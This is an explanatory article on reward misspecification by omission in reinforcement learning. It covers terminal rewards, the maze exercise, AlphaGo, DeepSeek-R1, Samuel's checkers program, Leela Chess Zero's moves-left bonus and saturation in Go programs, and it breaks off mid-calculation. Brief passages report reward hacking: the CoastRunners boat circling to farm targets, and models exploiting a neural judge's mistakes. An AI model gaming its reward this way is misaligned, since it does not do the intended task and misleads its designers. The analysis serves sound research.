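# Reward Misspecification by Omission: Agents Rewarded Only for the Final Outcome

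## What a win-or-lose reward says and what it omits

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total. The designer's goals influence the agent only through these rewards. For many tasks, designers use a terminal reward, which is given only when the task ends and depends only on the outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A terminal reward carries no direct information about how the agent won. If the designer also cares about the speed, the margin, the route, or the soundness of the reasoning, the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. This is reward misspecification by omission.

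A simple example is an exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook in which a designer wants a robot to run a maze. The robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and the learning algorithm maximises the total reward per run. After a while the robot shows no further improvement, and the exercise asks what is going wrong and whether the designer has communicated the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of study notes that reproduces the exercise, answers that this reward amounts to the instruction "finish the maze eventually", so a robot that has learned to finish it somehow cannot do better. The total reward is 1 whether the robot escapes in 20 moves or 2,000, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster.

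Even at the start, the robot may have had no way to earn more reward. In a finite maze with no traps and no time limit, a robot that moves at random eventually finds the exit with probability 1, so it already earns the maximum reward.

### The vocabulary of reward

A state is the situation at one moment: the robot's square in the maze, or the position on a chessboard. An action is something the agent can do there. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards marked down:

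$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The maze exercise uses $\gamma = 1$, so delay does not reduce a reward's value.

With a terminal reward, every term except the last is zero, so the return from the start of the episode is $\gamma^{T-1} R_T$. When $\gamma = 1$, this is just $R_T$, so the return doesn't depend on the length of the episode, and more training doesn't change that.

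The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Tasks with terminal rewards tend to have many optimal policies. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and $\gamma$ is 1, then the value of a state is the probability of winning from it.

### Learning from the final result

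Game programs rely on that identity. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion at Go, a board game in which the players surround territory and count points at the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) sets the reward to zero for every move before the last, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. A neural network called the value network was trained to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many continuations. It favours moves with a high average evaluation so far, plus a bonus for moves that a second network rates as likely and that the search has seldom tried. At the end of each simulation, the program blends the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end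 of the game, and adds the result to the running average for every move on the path. It then plays the move it has visited most. Points matter only for deciding who won, so AlphaGo "optimizes its chance of winning, not its margin of victory", as the Go software maker SmartGo puts it.

A language model can learn from a final result in a similar way, and the reward is then called outcome reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this kind of training in unusual detail. For each question, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero writes 16 answers, each preceded by its reasoning. Simple rules determine the scores. A checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler runs code against a set of tests. (A second reward of equal weight covers format, mainly whether the reasoning sits inside the right tags.) The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from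 each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the format is fine throughout and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the texts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. A concise proof and a rambling one get the same +1.7 if both end in the right number. If all 16 answers are correct, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, even if one answer is very clear and another is barely legible.

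### Misspecification by omission

So here is the definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ from the start of an episode. A reward is subject to misspecification by omission when there are two policies with

$$J(\pi_A) \approx J(\pi_B)$$

and the designer clearly prefers $\pi_A$. The feature that separates them is the omitted quality. The approximate sign covers both exact ties and gaps so small that the noise in the agent's estimates swamps them. Training under such a reward doesn't push the agent towards the worse behaviour. It leaves the matter to accident: the initial weights, the order in which the agent happened to explore, habits left over from earlier training. That makes the fault easy to miss, since the agent may well behave nicely for a time.

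Not every silence in a reward is a fault, though, and three cases need separating.

A reward for the final outcome alone omits nothing if the designer has no other preference. In a Virginia Tech problem set, a knight must reach the upper right corner of a chessboard. The *CS 4804 Homework 8 Solution Sketches* put a reward on reaching the corner and zero everywhere else, with no discount, because the problem gives no reason to want few moves. Every square then has the same value, and the policy picks any legal move with equal probability. Moving at random is a correct solution to this problem. The next problem asks for the fastest route (six moves suffice from any square), and the same reward is now inadequate. Detecting an omission therefore requires knowing what the designer wants as well as what the reward is.

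A win-or-lose reward can encourage a quality it omits if that quality affects winning. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess and shogi, gets a score of −1, 0 or +1 at the end of each game and no other reward, so nothing directly rewards good openings. Yet *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero independently found each of the twelve most common human openings and played them often during training. It also lost none of its 100 match games against the champion program Stockfish. A designer who wants sound openings because they win games can leave them out of the reward, since the final result already measures them indirectly. This works only if the quality changes the chance of winning enough for the learning algorithm to detect, which it may not do in a game that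 is all but decided.

**The omitted quality matters in itself.** DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, but its reasoning read poorly and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer. The same training had produced checking and reflection, which nobody had rewarded either. The natural explanation is that checking one's work helps to get the answer right and sticking to one language doesn't. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly lowered performance, which supports the explanation, because rewarding readability should have done no harm if readability led to correct answers. The company kept the reward anyway because people like to be able to read the reasoning.

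A designer can test whether a quality matters apart from its effect on winning by comparing two wins, one with the quality and one without. If the designer would prefer the win with the quality, then the quality matters in itself, and a terminal reward will not reliably produce it. Many qualities matter both in themselves and as a means to winning. For example, a delivery robot's speed may decide whether it meets a deadline, and it still affects the electricity bill when the robot meets every deadline easily.

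### Three faults that look similar

The best-known example of a bad reward involves a game score rather than a win-or-lose outcome. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the agent was rewarded with the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

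CoastRunners also has an omission, since the score doesn't directly reward progress around the course. But it also rewards the wrong behavior, because circling scores strictly higher than finishing. When two policies tie exactly, any bonus for the better one, however small, breaks the tie. In CoastRunners, a tiny bonus for finishing would change nothing, because the boat would lose far more points from missed targets than it gained. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as shaping rewards, meaning rewards added along the way to make a task easier to learn, which in this case changed the optimal policy.

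An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still headed for the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward during training only because the coin was always at the end. In a level with the coin elsewhere, the same reward is given only for reaching the coin, as the designer wanted, so this is not a case of omission. More varied levels address the fault without changing the reward. More varied mazes would not help the maze robot, because in every maze a slow escape earns as much as a fast one.

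The remaining fault is a reward too rare to learn from, and Ghugare, in *Chapter 3 solutions*, interprets the maze exercise as an example. The robot moves at random at first and may take a very long time to escape even once. When it does, the +1 raises the value only of states near the exit, and the robot must escape many more times before the reward affects the value of the starting state.

The exercise's wording, "no improvement in escaping", fits either reading, and watching the robot would show which is right. The reward is too rare if the robot hardly ever gets out, and it omits speed if the robot always gets out but by an aimless route. The difference matters because longer training and better exploration can overcome a rare reward, but an agent whose reward omits speed has no incentive to hurry, however long it trains. Ghugare's remedy, a reward of −1 for every step until the robot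 escapes, addresses both faults, which is probably why people confuse them.

### Why designers pay for the result anyway

Terminal rewards are common partly because outcomes are easy to check. A few lines of code can check whether a game is won, a number is correct or a program passes its tests, and can do so millions of times with little compute. Judging the quality of the play or the reasoning generally takes a person or another neural network. DeepSeek-AI declined to use neural networks as judges on reasoning tasks because it had seen this lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

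The other attraction of a terminal reward is that it does not prescribe a method. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game, whereas one rewarded only for winning can learn when captures help, and may discover something its designers did not know. DeepSeek-AI explicitly gave this reason for putting no constraint on the content of its model's reasoning, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The accuracy figures suggest that this approach worked, although a single training run can't show how a model with more guidance would have done.

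A win-or-lose reward is easy to check and leaves the agent free to choose its method, but it can slow learning. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that a reward which aligns exactly with the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 upon success and 0 otherwise, and can be hard to learn from. Experts therefore often replace it with a denser reward that they find by ad hoc trial and error, though a dense reward can misdirect the agent, as it did in CoastRunners. The 1-or-0 example assumes that success is the whole of the true measure. If the designer also wants the robot to get out of the maze quickly, that reward omits part of what the designer wants.

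## Indifference: when every winning path scores the same

The maze robot receives a reward of 1 for any escape, however long it takes, so it has no reason to hurry. This tie between fast and slow wins can also stop an agent from winning at all. Suppose an agent is in a state with two actions, and the discount factor γ is 1. "Press" wins at once and gives a reward of 1. "Wait" gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state.

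Pressing is worth 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because the value of an action assumes optimal play afterwards, and an agent that waits now can still press on the next step. Write $Q(a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally from then on, and $V$ for the best return available from the state. Then

$$Q(\text{press}) = 1, \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = 0 + \gamma V = 1.$$

A greedy policy always takes an action with the highest value. Here both actions have the highest value, so a policy that waits for ever is greedy even when the values are exactly correct, and it earns 0. A single wait is harmless because it only postpones the win. A policy that never stops waiting never wins, but the value of a single action doesn't show whether the policy will ever stop.

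Indifference occurs when the reward gives several behaviours the same return, as it does here for pressing now and pressing after a thousand waits. Suppose there are $k$ ways to wait and the agent breaks ties at random, choosing evenly among all $k+1$ actions. It presses with probability $1/(k+1)$ on each step, so it takes $k+1$ steps on average to win, or ten steps with nine ways to wait and a hundred with ninety-nine. The agent still wins every episode, so a designer who looks only at the win rate will not notice the delay.

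With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pressing immediately is still worth 1, but waiting once and then pressing is worth 0.99. This breaks the tie, so a greedy agent with correct values presses immediately. Any discount factor below 1 would also break the tie in this example, but its exact value matters once the agent's estimates contain errors.

### What decides between tied actions

When every winning path earns the same reward, the agent's choice depends on incidental details such as its initial estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of each action's value. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated action in the next state. If it moves halfway each time, with γ = 1 and both estimates starting at 0, the first press raises the estimate for pressing to 0.5. A wait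 after that raises the estimate for waiting to 0.25, halfway to 0.5. The estimate for waiting can catch up with the estimate for pressing but never overtake it, so the agent learns to press.

If both estimates instead start at 2, which is too high, the first press lowers the estimate for pressing to 1.5. The target for waiting is the highest estimate in the state, which is now waiting's own estimate of 2, so that estimate never changes and the agent waits forever. Waiting can't correct an overestimate because the equation for the state's value, $V = \max(1, V)$, holds for every $V$ of 1 or more. With γ = 0.99, the target for waiting starts at 1.98 and drops a little with each update, so waiting's estimate falls until it is below the estimate for pressing.

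Exploration can hide this fault. Suppose the waiting agent picks a random action on one step in ten. Half of those random actions are presses, so it presses on 5% of steps and wins after 20 steps on average. Every training episode ends in a win, but if the designer switches exploration off for deployment, the agent never presses and so never wins.

Algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly do no better. If the agent presses with probability $p$, its expected return is 1 for every $p$ above zero. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.99 doesn't increase the return, so apart from random drift, $p$ stays at the value set by the initial weights.

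A large neural network rarely gives exactly equal estimates to moves whose true values are identical, because each estimate has its own small error. An error in the third decimal place can then determine the move. This is worse than choosing at random because the network makes the same error each time it encounters the same state. The agent can therefore repeat a loop indefinitely, whereas random choices would eventually break the loop.

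Programs that search ahead have further accidental tie-breakers. AlphaZero and its imitators choose which moves to examine much as AlphaGo does, by adding to each move's average evaluation a bonus of the form

$$U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $P$ is the probability the network gave the move before searching, $N$ counts the visits to the position, $n$ counts the visits to the move and $c$ is a constant. If every move has the same average evaluation, the visits settle roughly in proportion to $P$. The program then plays the move that its network already favoured, and all the searching has changed nothing. Even the order in which a program lists the legal moves can matter. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, the release notes of an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, record one such case in 2020. To speed up the search, the developers began sorting moves by the network's probabilities.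 As a side effect, the order of move generation no longer always dominated the tie-breaks.

A short look-ahead can break ties usefully, but only by luck. If a program can find a win three moves away but not one ten moves away, it gives the nearer win a higher score. A program with better knowledge loses this advantage because it gives both positions the full score for a win.

### Samuel's sense of direction

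Arthur Samuel ran into this problem with one of the first programs that learned. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes a checkers program for the IBM 704 computer that looked a few moves ahead and scored the boards it reached, mainly by which side had more pieces. The program then worked backwards through the tree of moves, on the assumption that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent would pick the lowest.

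The simplest kind of learning in the program was rote memory. The program stored the boards that came up in play, each with the score that the look-ahead had produced. Suppose it looks three plies ahead, a ply being one move by one player. If the look-ahead ends on a stored board, that board's score already reflects a three-ply search, so the program has in effect looked six plies ahead. It stores the new score too, and a later game can add another three plies.

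Samuel illustrates the problem with an ending in which one side has two kings and the other has one. (A piece that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king and can then move backwards as well as forwards.) The side with two kings wins from practically every arrangement. In time, the program will have stored all these arrangements, each with a winning score. It then looks ahead along every possible path and finds a win at the end of each. Only one of the first moves may lie on the direct path, and the others may waste time, but the program can't tell them apart by their scores.

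This is the press-or-wait problem in checkers, and learning caused it. A program that recognised only a few of these wins would have some reason to head for them, but once it recognises them all, its scores no longer distinguish a position it can win from a game it has already won.

The remedy was to give the program what Samuel called a sense of direction. Each time a score passes back through one ply of the look-ahead, the program moves it slightly closer to zero. If a win is worth 1,000 and the reduction is 1 per ply, a win five plies away scores 995 and a win nine plies away scores 991, so the program chooses the quicker win. For the losing side the scores are −995 and −991, so the program chooses the slower loss. The reduction has to be small enough that even the slowest win still scores more than any position that is not a win.

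According to the paper's abstract, the program received the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and a rough list of features that might matter. Samuel adds that direction is very important even in a program that does no learning, and that several of his early attempts at learning failed because he had not properly accounted for it. He gives no figures for those failures and doesn't compare the program with and without the rule, so this is a designer's testimony rather than an experiment. It is still credible, because the argument about the two kings shows why a program without a sense of direction would stall.

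Conventional chess programs still work this way. Stockfish, for instance, scores a forced checkmate as a large constant minus the number of plies needed to reach it.

### Endgame tables with and without distance

Chess shows the same problem clearly, because the true values of positions with few pieces are known. An endgame table lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces and the result of perfect play from each. Programs build these tables by working backwards from all the checkmates. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) note in *On the Road to Perfection?* that the tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces.

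The simplest table stores only win, draw or loss. A player who consults it will never throw away a win in a single move, but may still fail to win. With a king and queen against a lone king, the player can move the queen back and forth between two squares, and every position in the cycle has the entry "win". The table contains perfectly correct values, as in press-or-wait, and a player who follows them need not make any progress. (Under the actual rules the game would end as a draw once the same position had occurred three times.)

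Other tables also store a distance. The most direct measure is depth to mate, the number of plies to checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. If the winner always chooses the shortest win, this number falls with every ply, say from 21 to 20 to 19, so no position can repeat and the winner must eventually reach checkmate.

A third measure, distance to zeroing (DTZ), accounts for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. DTZ counts the plies to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the fifty-move count. A player who follows DTZ makes progress, though perhaps by an odd route, since giving away a piece also leads to a capture. Leela Chess Zero has an option that restricts the program to the winning table moves with the shortest DTZ. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine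 parameters* describes the resulting play as faster but not necessarily optimal, and lists the option as off by default.

A program that treats all table wins as equal may also sacrifice a lot of material to reach one. In the 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's seventeenth season, a 100-game match between Leela and Stockfish, Leela finished game 36 with a rook sacrifice that led to a won six-piece ending in the tables. In *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report*, glbchess64, who follows the project, calls the move trolling, computer-chess fans' usual word for pointless or teasing moves in a won position. A human player would keep the rook to be safe, but a program that already has the win in its tables gains no points by keeping it.

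### Leela Chess Zero and the moves-left output

Leela has the same problem in positions that no table covers. Like AlphaZero, it learns from the results of self-play games. Its evaluation, $Q$, runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In a won endgame, every move that keeps the win has a true value of +1, whether mate takes 5 moves or 105.

In a game from June 2020, Leela had the white pieces against Stockfish 11, and by move 30 both programs put White ahead by the equivalent of more than ten pawns. On move 31 Leela could have continued with a queen check, but it played something else and took more than 180 further moves to give checkmate. The person who reported the game then had Stockfish play on from move 31, starting with the queen check, and it gave mate on move 52. Both versions end in a full point for White, so the result does not reflect how much longer Leela took.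 The game comes from a single forum report and was posted because it was so extreme, so it cannot show how often this happens.

A program may be able to take so long without spoiling the result because each pawn move or capture restarts the fifty-move count. It can wait for more than forty moves, make a pawn move when the draw comes near, and start again. With three or four pawn moves or captures in reserve, it has room for some 150 to 200 idle moves. In the forum discussion *Why Lc0 eval (in cp) is asymmetric against AB engines?*, one participant described similar behaviour, saying that Leela tended to turn passive in positions it rated as winning and that this seemed somehow related to the fifty-move rule.

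Leela Chess Zero's developers responded by adding a "moves left head", a network output that predicts how much longer the game will last (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). They hoped the search could use this prediction to take shorter routes to a win, with less "shuffling" of pieces. They also proposed using it while generating training games, so that the network might learn purposeful moves even when a later search didn't use the prediction.

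The reward does not change. The network still learns its evaluation from wins, draws and losses, and it separately learns to predict how long games will last. Unlike a table's depth to mate, this prediction depends on the kind of play seen in training. If Leela takes more moves than necessary to win its training games, the predictions will be long as well. They can still be useful, because the search only has to identify which of two moves leads to the shorter game.

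The search turns the prediction into a small bonus. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a move is expected to shorten the game. For the winning side, the settings in *Engine parameters* amount to

$$\text{bonus} = \operatorname{clip}(s\,\Delta,\,-m,\,+m)\times\left(a + b\,|Q| + d\,Q^2\right).$$

The slope $s$ sets how much each unit of length counts, and "clip" keeps the product between $-m$ and $+m$, where $m$ is 0.03 by default. The factor in brackets makes the bonus depend on how decisive the position is. With the defaults of $a = 0$, $b = 1.65$ and $d = -0.65$, this factor equals 1 when the win is certain. For the losing side, the sign flips, so longer games earn the bonus. The bonus applies only when $|Q|$ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. In version 0.30.0, Leela Chess Zero made the effect grow smoothly as $|Q|$ rises above the threshold.

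The documentation prints the default slope as 0.00, presumably because it rounds to two decimals, while Leela's recent tournament settings use 0.0027. Haque and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a count of plies, so with the tournament setting, a move that shortens the game by ten plies gets a bonus of about 0.027 when $Q$ is close to 1. Suppose a slow move, which leaves the expected length unchanged, has an evaluation of 0.990 and this quicker move has 0.985. The bonus raises the quick move to about 1.012, so the program prefers it. If the quick move had an evaluation of only 0.950, the bonus would raise it to about 0.977, and the program would choose the slow move.

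The bonus does more than break ties. The program may accept an evaluation up to 0.06 lower to win faster, if the quick move gains the full 0.03 and the slow one loses the same amount for lengthening the game. That is 3 percentage points of expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. In theory this makes the win somewhat less certain, but the differences between winning moves are often smaller than the network's errors, and a bonus that broke only exact ties would almost never apply.

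Leela Chess Zero's record of its tournament settings first lists the bonus in the season 18 final in 2020, with a maximum of 0.2, a slope of 0.007 and no threshold. The developers cut the maximum to 0.02 and the slope to 0.002 for the season 21 final. In seasons 24 to 26 they used a slope of 0.0027 and a threshold of 0.8, so the bonus applied only in positions where the program expected to score at least 90%.

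Ordinary users got the feature later. Version 0.26.0 came with a network that could predict game length, but the default threshold was 1.0, so the bonus never took effect. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, a copy of the release notes on a site that indexes open-source software, the developers revised the defaults in version 0.28.0 and raised the threshold from 0 to 0.8 in version 0.30.0. Under the currently documented defaults, a user whose network predicts game length gets the bonus without changing any settings.

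### Did it work?

The evidence that Leela's games became shorter is mostly anecdotal. Richardson wrote in *Lc0 Game Length*, a 2021 forum discussion, that the output did not appear to add playing strength but did tend to reduce Leela's trolling in endgames. He gave no game lengths. That same year, a participant on the project's mailing list complained that Leela lacked the measurements and experiments needed to tell whether the output had helped.

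Lothar, posting on a German computer-chess forum, passed on another user's results from 100-game matches between versions of Leela and Stockfish 11. Five networks with the moves-left output scored between 50.5 and 54.5 points, averaging 53, and one network without it scored 48.5. This is weak evidence that the output makes Leela stronger, because the error on each rating was about 32 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, and the best and worst versions of Leela were only 43 points apart. The networks also came from different training runs, and the one without the output ran on an older version of the program. Both sides also had six-piece endgame tables, which take over in some of the positions where the output might matter most.

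The championship results cannot settle it either. Leela won the season 17 final 52.5 to 47.5 without the moves-left bonus, and lost the season 18 final 46.5 to 53.5 with it. But the organisers changed the hardware between the two matches, and both teams entered new versions. A proper test would use a single network to play the same openings with the bonus on and off, and compare scores and game lengths.

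### Whether a slow win matters

A chess win scores one point whether it comes on move 40 or move 200, so one can argue that Leela has no fault to correct. Its record supports this. Leela had just beaten Stockfish when the season 17 report described it as tending to grind opponents down rather than look for the quickest mate. Anyone who objects only to the wasted computing time can agree to stop games early. In *Lc0 Game Length*, another participant remarked that there was no need to play on once the advantage reached five pawns.

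Rewarding speed can also reduce an agent's chance of winning, because the agent may choose a sharp attack when a slow squeeze would be safer. Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, a mailing-list thread named after a Go program, suggested that Leela's training should value a mate on move 20 more than a mate on move 197. One reply agreed that this might help the network discover more tactics, but warned that it would be worth little if it reduced the chance of winning.

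This objection overlooks that delaying a win may put it at risk. Each extra move is another chance to blunder, to allow an endless series of checks (a draw), or to run short of time. *The new MLH settings*, a thread on a chess website's forum, gives this as a reason for using the moves-left output: in endgames, Leela rates nearly every move as winning and can therefore fail to win.

Leela has failed to win many won positions, but it's harder to show that indifference was the cause. glbchess64 reports that Leela sometimes lost its advantage to perpetual check. In games 18 and 49 of the season 17 final, it missed wins when short of time. In game 58 it was three pawns ahead by its own evaluation and failed to win, which glbchess64 attributes to Leela's difficulty with queens on an open board. These are failures of calculation. Slow play may have contributed by using up the clock, but the report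 doesn't establish that.

Forum statistics have the same weakness. In the discussion about Leela's asymmetric evaluations, one participant put Leela's score at 80 to 85% against an equally strong version of Stockfish, starting from early middlegame positions that Leela rated three to four pawns ahead. The participant attributed the shortfall mainly to failure to convert, including blunders. Another replied that Leela's evaluations come out too high because its search concentrates on good moves and averages over them. If so, some of those positions were less favorable than Leela's ratings suggested.

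*Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela* (Laskos, October 2020) reports a match that began from endgame positions. Leela and Fruit 2.1, a much older program, won 17 games each and drew 66. Laskos concluded that Leela was as weak as Fruit in endgames, but acknowledged that probably nobody knew which of the starting positions were winning, so a draw might have been a wasted win or a correct result.

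Haque and colleagues removed the uncertainty by using endgame tables. They tested Leela on every non-trivial position in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, and counted a mistake whenever its move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The strongest network, using 400 search simulations per move, made no mistakes with three pieces. With four pieces it made 714 in about 20.6 million positions, or one in 29,000. In won positions with a king and a pawn on each side, the error rate fell from 0.44% with no search to 0.010% with 400 simulations and 0.0015% with 1,600.

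Some of these errors were misjudgements. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew, yet the network gave the drawing move the highest value, 0.91. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. A preference for quick wins would not have helped in this position, because the network was wrong about which moves won.

Still, the measurements allow a rough estimate of what dawdling costs. Suppose that on each move the program throws away a won position with probability $p$, and that it needs $n$ moves to win. Its chance of spoiling the win is

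$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If we use the 400-simulation error rate for king and pawn against king and pawn, $p$ is about 0.0001. A win that takes 20 moves then fails about 0.2% of the time, and one that takes 200 moves fails about 2% of the time. The risk would be higher against a real opponent, who will steer towards difficult positions, because the calculation treats every position as equally likely. It would also be higher in endings with more than four pieces, which often occur in real games.

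In queen versus rook endings, Leela with 400 simulations erred only in positions with a large decision depth, which for a won position means the number of plies to mate. Search reliably handled positions close to mate. A program that drifts away from mate therefore moves into positions where it makes mistakes, even if every move along the way preserves the win.

These numbers partly support both sides. Slowness does put the result at risk, so a reward for winning gives some incentive for speed. But on this estimate, one extra idle move spoils only about one win in 10,000, which is far too few for a learning algorithm to detect amid the noise of individual games. A designer who wants Leela to finish promptly has to add a separate incentive. Haque and colleagues counted any move that kept the win as correct, however slow, and did not establish how often a program would keep making such moves,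 drift further from mate, and run into the fifty-move rule.

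## Saturation: why Go programs give points away when ahead

Wins in Go vary in margin, unlike Leela's slow wins in chess, which all count the same. Each player scores a point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround at the end of the game, and the higher total wins. White gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, to make up for Black moving first, and the half point prevents ties.

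AlphaGo, whose reward ignored the margin of victory, often won by very little. Commentary on its games against itself describes leads of 1.5 or 2.5 points that shrank over the last twenty moves or so to half a point, the smallest possible margin, but never became losses. Go players call a move slack if it gives up points that another move would have kept. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019), a paper about a Go program of the same name, describes AlphaGo's slack moves as common knowledge among Go players and attributes them to the win-or-lose reward.

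The cause is similar to the indifference that made Leela wander, except that the moves here are not exactly tied. Until a game is settled, a lead of 20 points is slightly safer than a lead of 18, so AlphaGo has a reason to keep the two points, but the difference is too small for the program to detect. This is called saturation, which means that the estimated win probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that good and poor moves are hard to tell apart.

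### What two points are worth

Morandin and colleagues model a player's chance of winning as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Write $m$ for the lead that the player can expect at the end of the game, komi included. The chance of winning is then

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

The win probability is one half at $m = 0$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve and measures how settled the game is, so a small lead is more likely to win when $\beta$ is larger.

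Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and a slack move loses two points. The table gives the drop in win probability at three leads and the number of simulated games a program would need to detect it.

| Lead before and after | Win probability before and after | Loss | Playouts per move to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to −1 | 0.622 to 0.378 | 0.245 | about 30 |
| +10 to +8 | 0.9933 to 0.9820 | 0.011 | about 760 |
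| +20 to +18 | 0.99995 to 0.99988 | 0.00008 | about 111,000 |

The same two points matter about 3,000 times less at +20 than in a close game. The slope of the curve shows why:

$$\frac{dP}{dm} = \beta P(1-P)$$

In an even game, one point is worth $\beta/4$, or 0.125 here. As $P$ approaches 1, the factor $1-P$ approaches zero, and so does the value of a point.

The curve gets steeper as the game goes on. Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in an earlier *SAI* paper on 7×7 boards, put the highest meaningful value of $\beta$ at around 10, because at the very end a single point takes the chance of winning from almost 0 to almost 1. With $\beta = 10$, letting a lead fall from 2.5 points to 0.5 lowers the chance of winning by only 0.007, but losing one more point lowers it by 0.987. So a program that maximises its chance of winning gains very little by defending a lead until only half a point remains,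 when defending it matters a great deal. This fits AlphaGo's games, where the lead shrank to half a point and stopped there.

### What a search can detect

Many Go programs before AlphaGo estimated a move's value by playing out random games from it and counting the wins. If the true chance of winning is $P$, the share of wins in $N$ playouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. For two moves with $N$ playouts each, the standard error of the difference is

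$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1(1-P_1)+P_2(1-P_2)}{N}}$$

The last column of the table gives the $N$ at which the true difference is twice this error. With 1,000 playouts per move, the error in the +20 case is about 0.0004, five times the difference that the program needs to detect. There is an 84% chance that both moves win all 1,000 playouts, in which case they tie exactly and the program chooses between them arbitrarily.

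Baudiš (2011), who developed the Go program Pachi, attributes the poor moves of playout programs in lopsided positions to this low signal-to-noise ratio. The same problem affects a program that is far behind. Its estimated chance of winning is about equally low for nearly every move, so it tends to pick the move that its random playouts overrate most, which is often a trap that any decent opponent can refute.

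For a program with a value network, sampling error matters less than the network's errors. Even an error of 0.001, which would be very small for a network, is more than ten times the difference in value between +20 and +18. A larger search helps by averaging over more positions, but it may not cancel errors that related positions share.

### Do slack moves buy safety?

Some slack moves are good judgement, because a player who is ahead should be willing to give up points for certainty. Suppose a program leads by 10 points with $\beta = 0.5$, and it gives up two points to protect a group of stones that the opponent might have captured. The lead falls to 8, but the game is now more settled, say with $\beta = 1$, and the chance of winning rises from 0.9933 to 0.9997. The move is correct for a program rewarded only for winning, though a spectator who counts points may call it slack.

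A move is wasteful if it lowers the lead without changing the risk of losing, when another move would have been equally safe and kept more points. The 7×7 paper has a clear example, a position in which White wins with every legal move, even a pass, but only one move wins by the largest margin. Any other move gives up points without making the win safer. Such choices are common in the late endgame because the borders are mostly settled, and commentary on AlphaGo's endgames describes points lost with no gain in safety.

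According to Baudiš's 2011 thesis on Pachi, *MCTS with Information Sharing*, a strong human with a large lead closes the last openings for attack, avoids unclear fights, and then extends the lead if possible. A playout program, by contrast, generally makes moves that do little for its safety and carelessly enters dangerous sequences.

Saturation allows slack moves but doesn't make them inevitable. Morandin and colleagues had 13 of their 7×7 networks choose a move in the test position where every move wins. Even when the search considered only the chance of winning, it found the highest-scoring move more than 90% of the time. This is probably because SAI trains on games with many different komi values, so the network learns to suggest moves that keep points that could decide a game under another komi. In two of the other four test positions, White was also winning by several points but could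 choose between a better and a worse win, and there the search picked the worse one more often.

### Why the score itself is a bad reward

Go programmers tried the obvious remedy early, rewarding the final score difference instead of the win, but programs that maximised the chance of winning turned out stronger. The 7×7 paper explains that the search averages results, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

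For example, suppose that move A always wins by 0.5 points. Move B wins by 60.5 points one time in ten and otherwise loses by 5.5. The average score is +0.5 for A and

$$0.1 \times 60.5 - 0.9 \times 5.5 = +1.1$$

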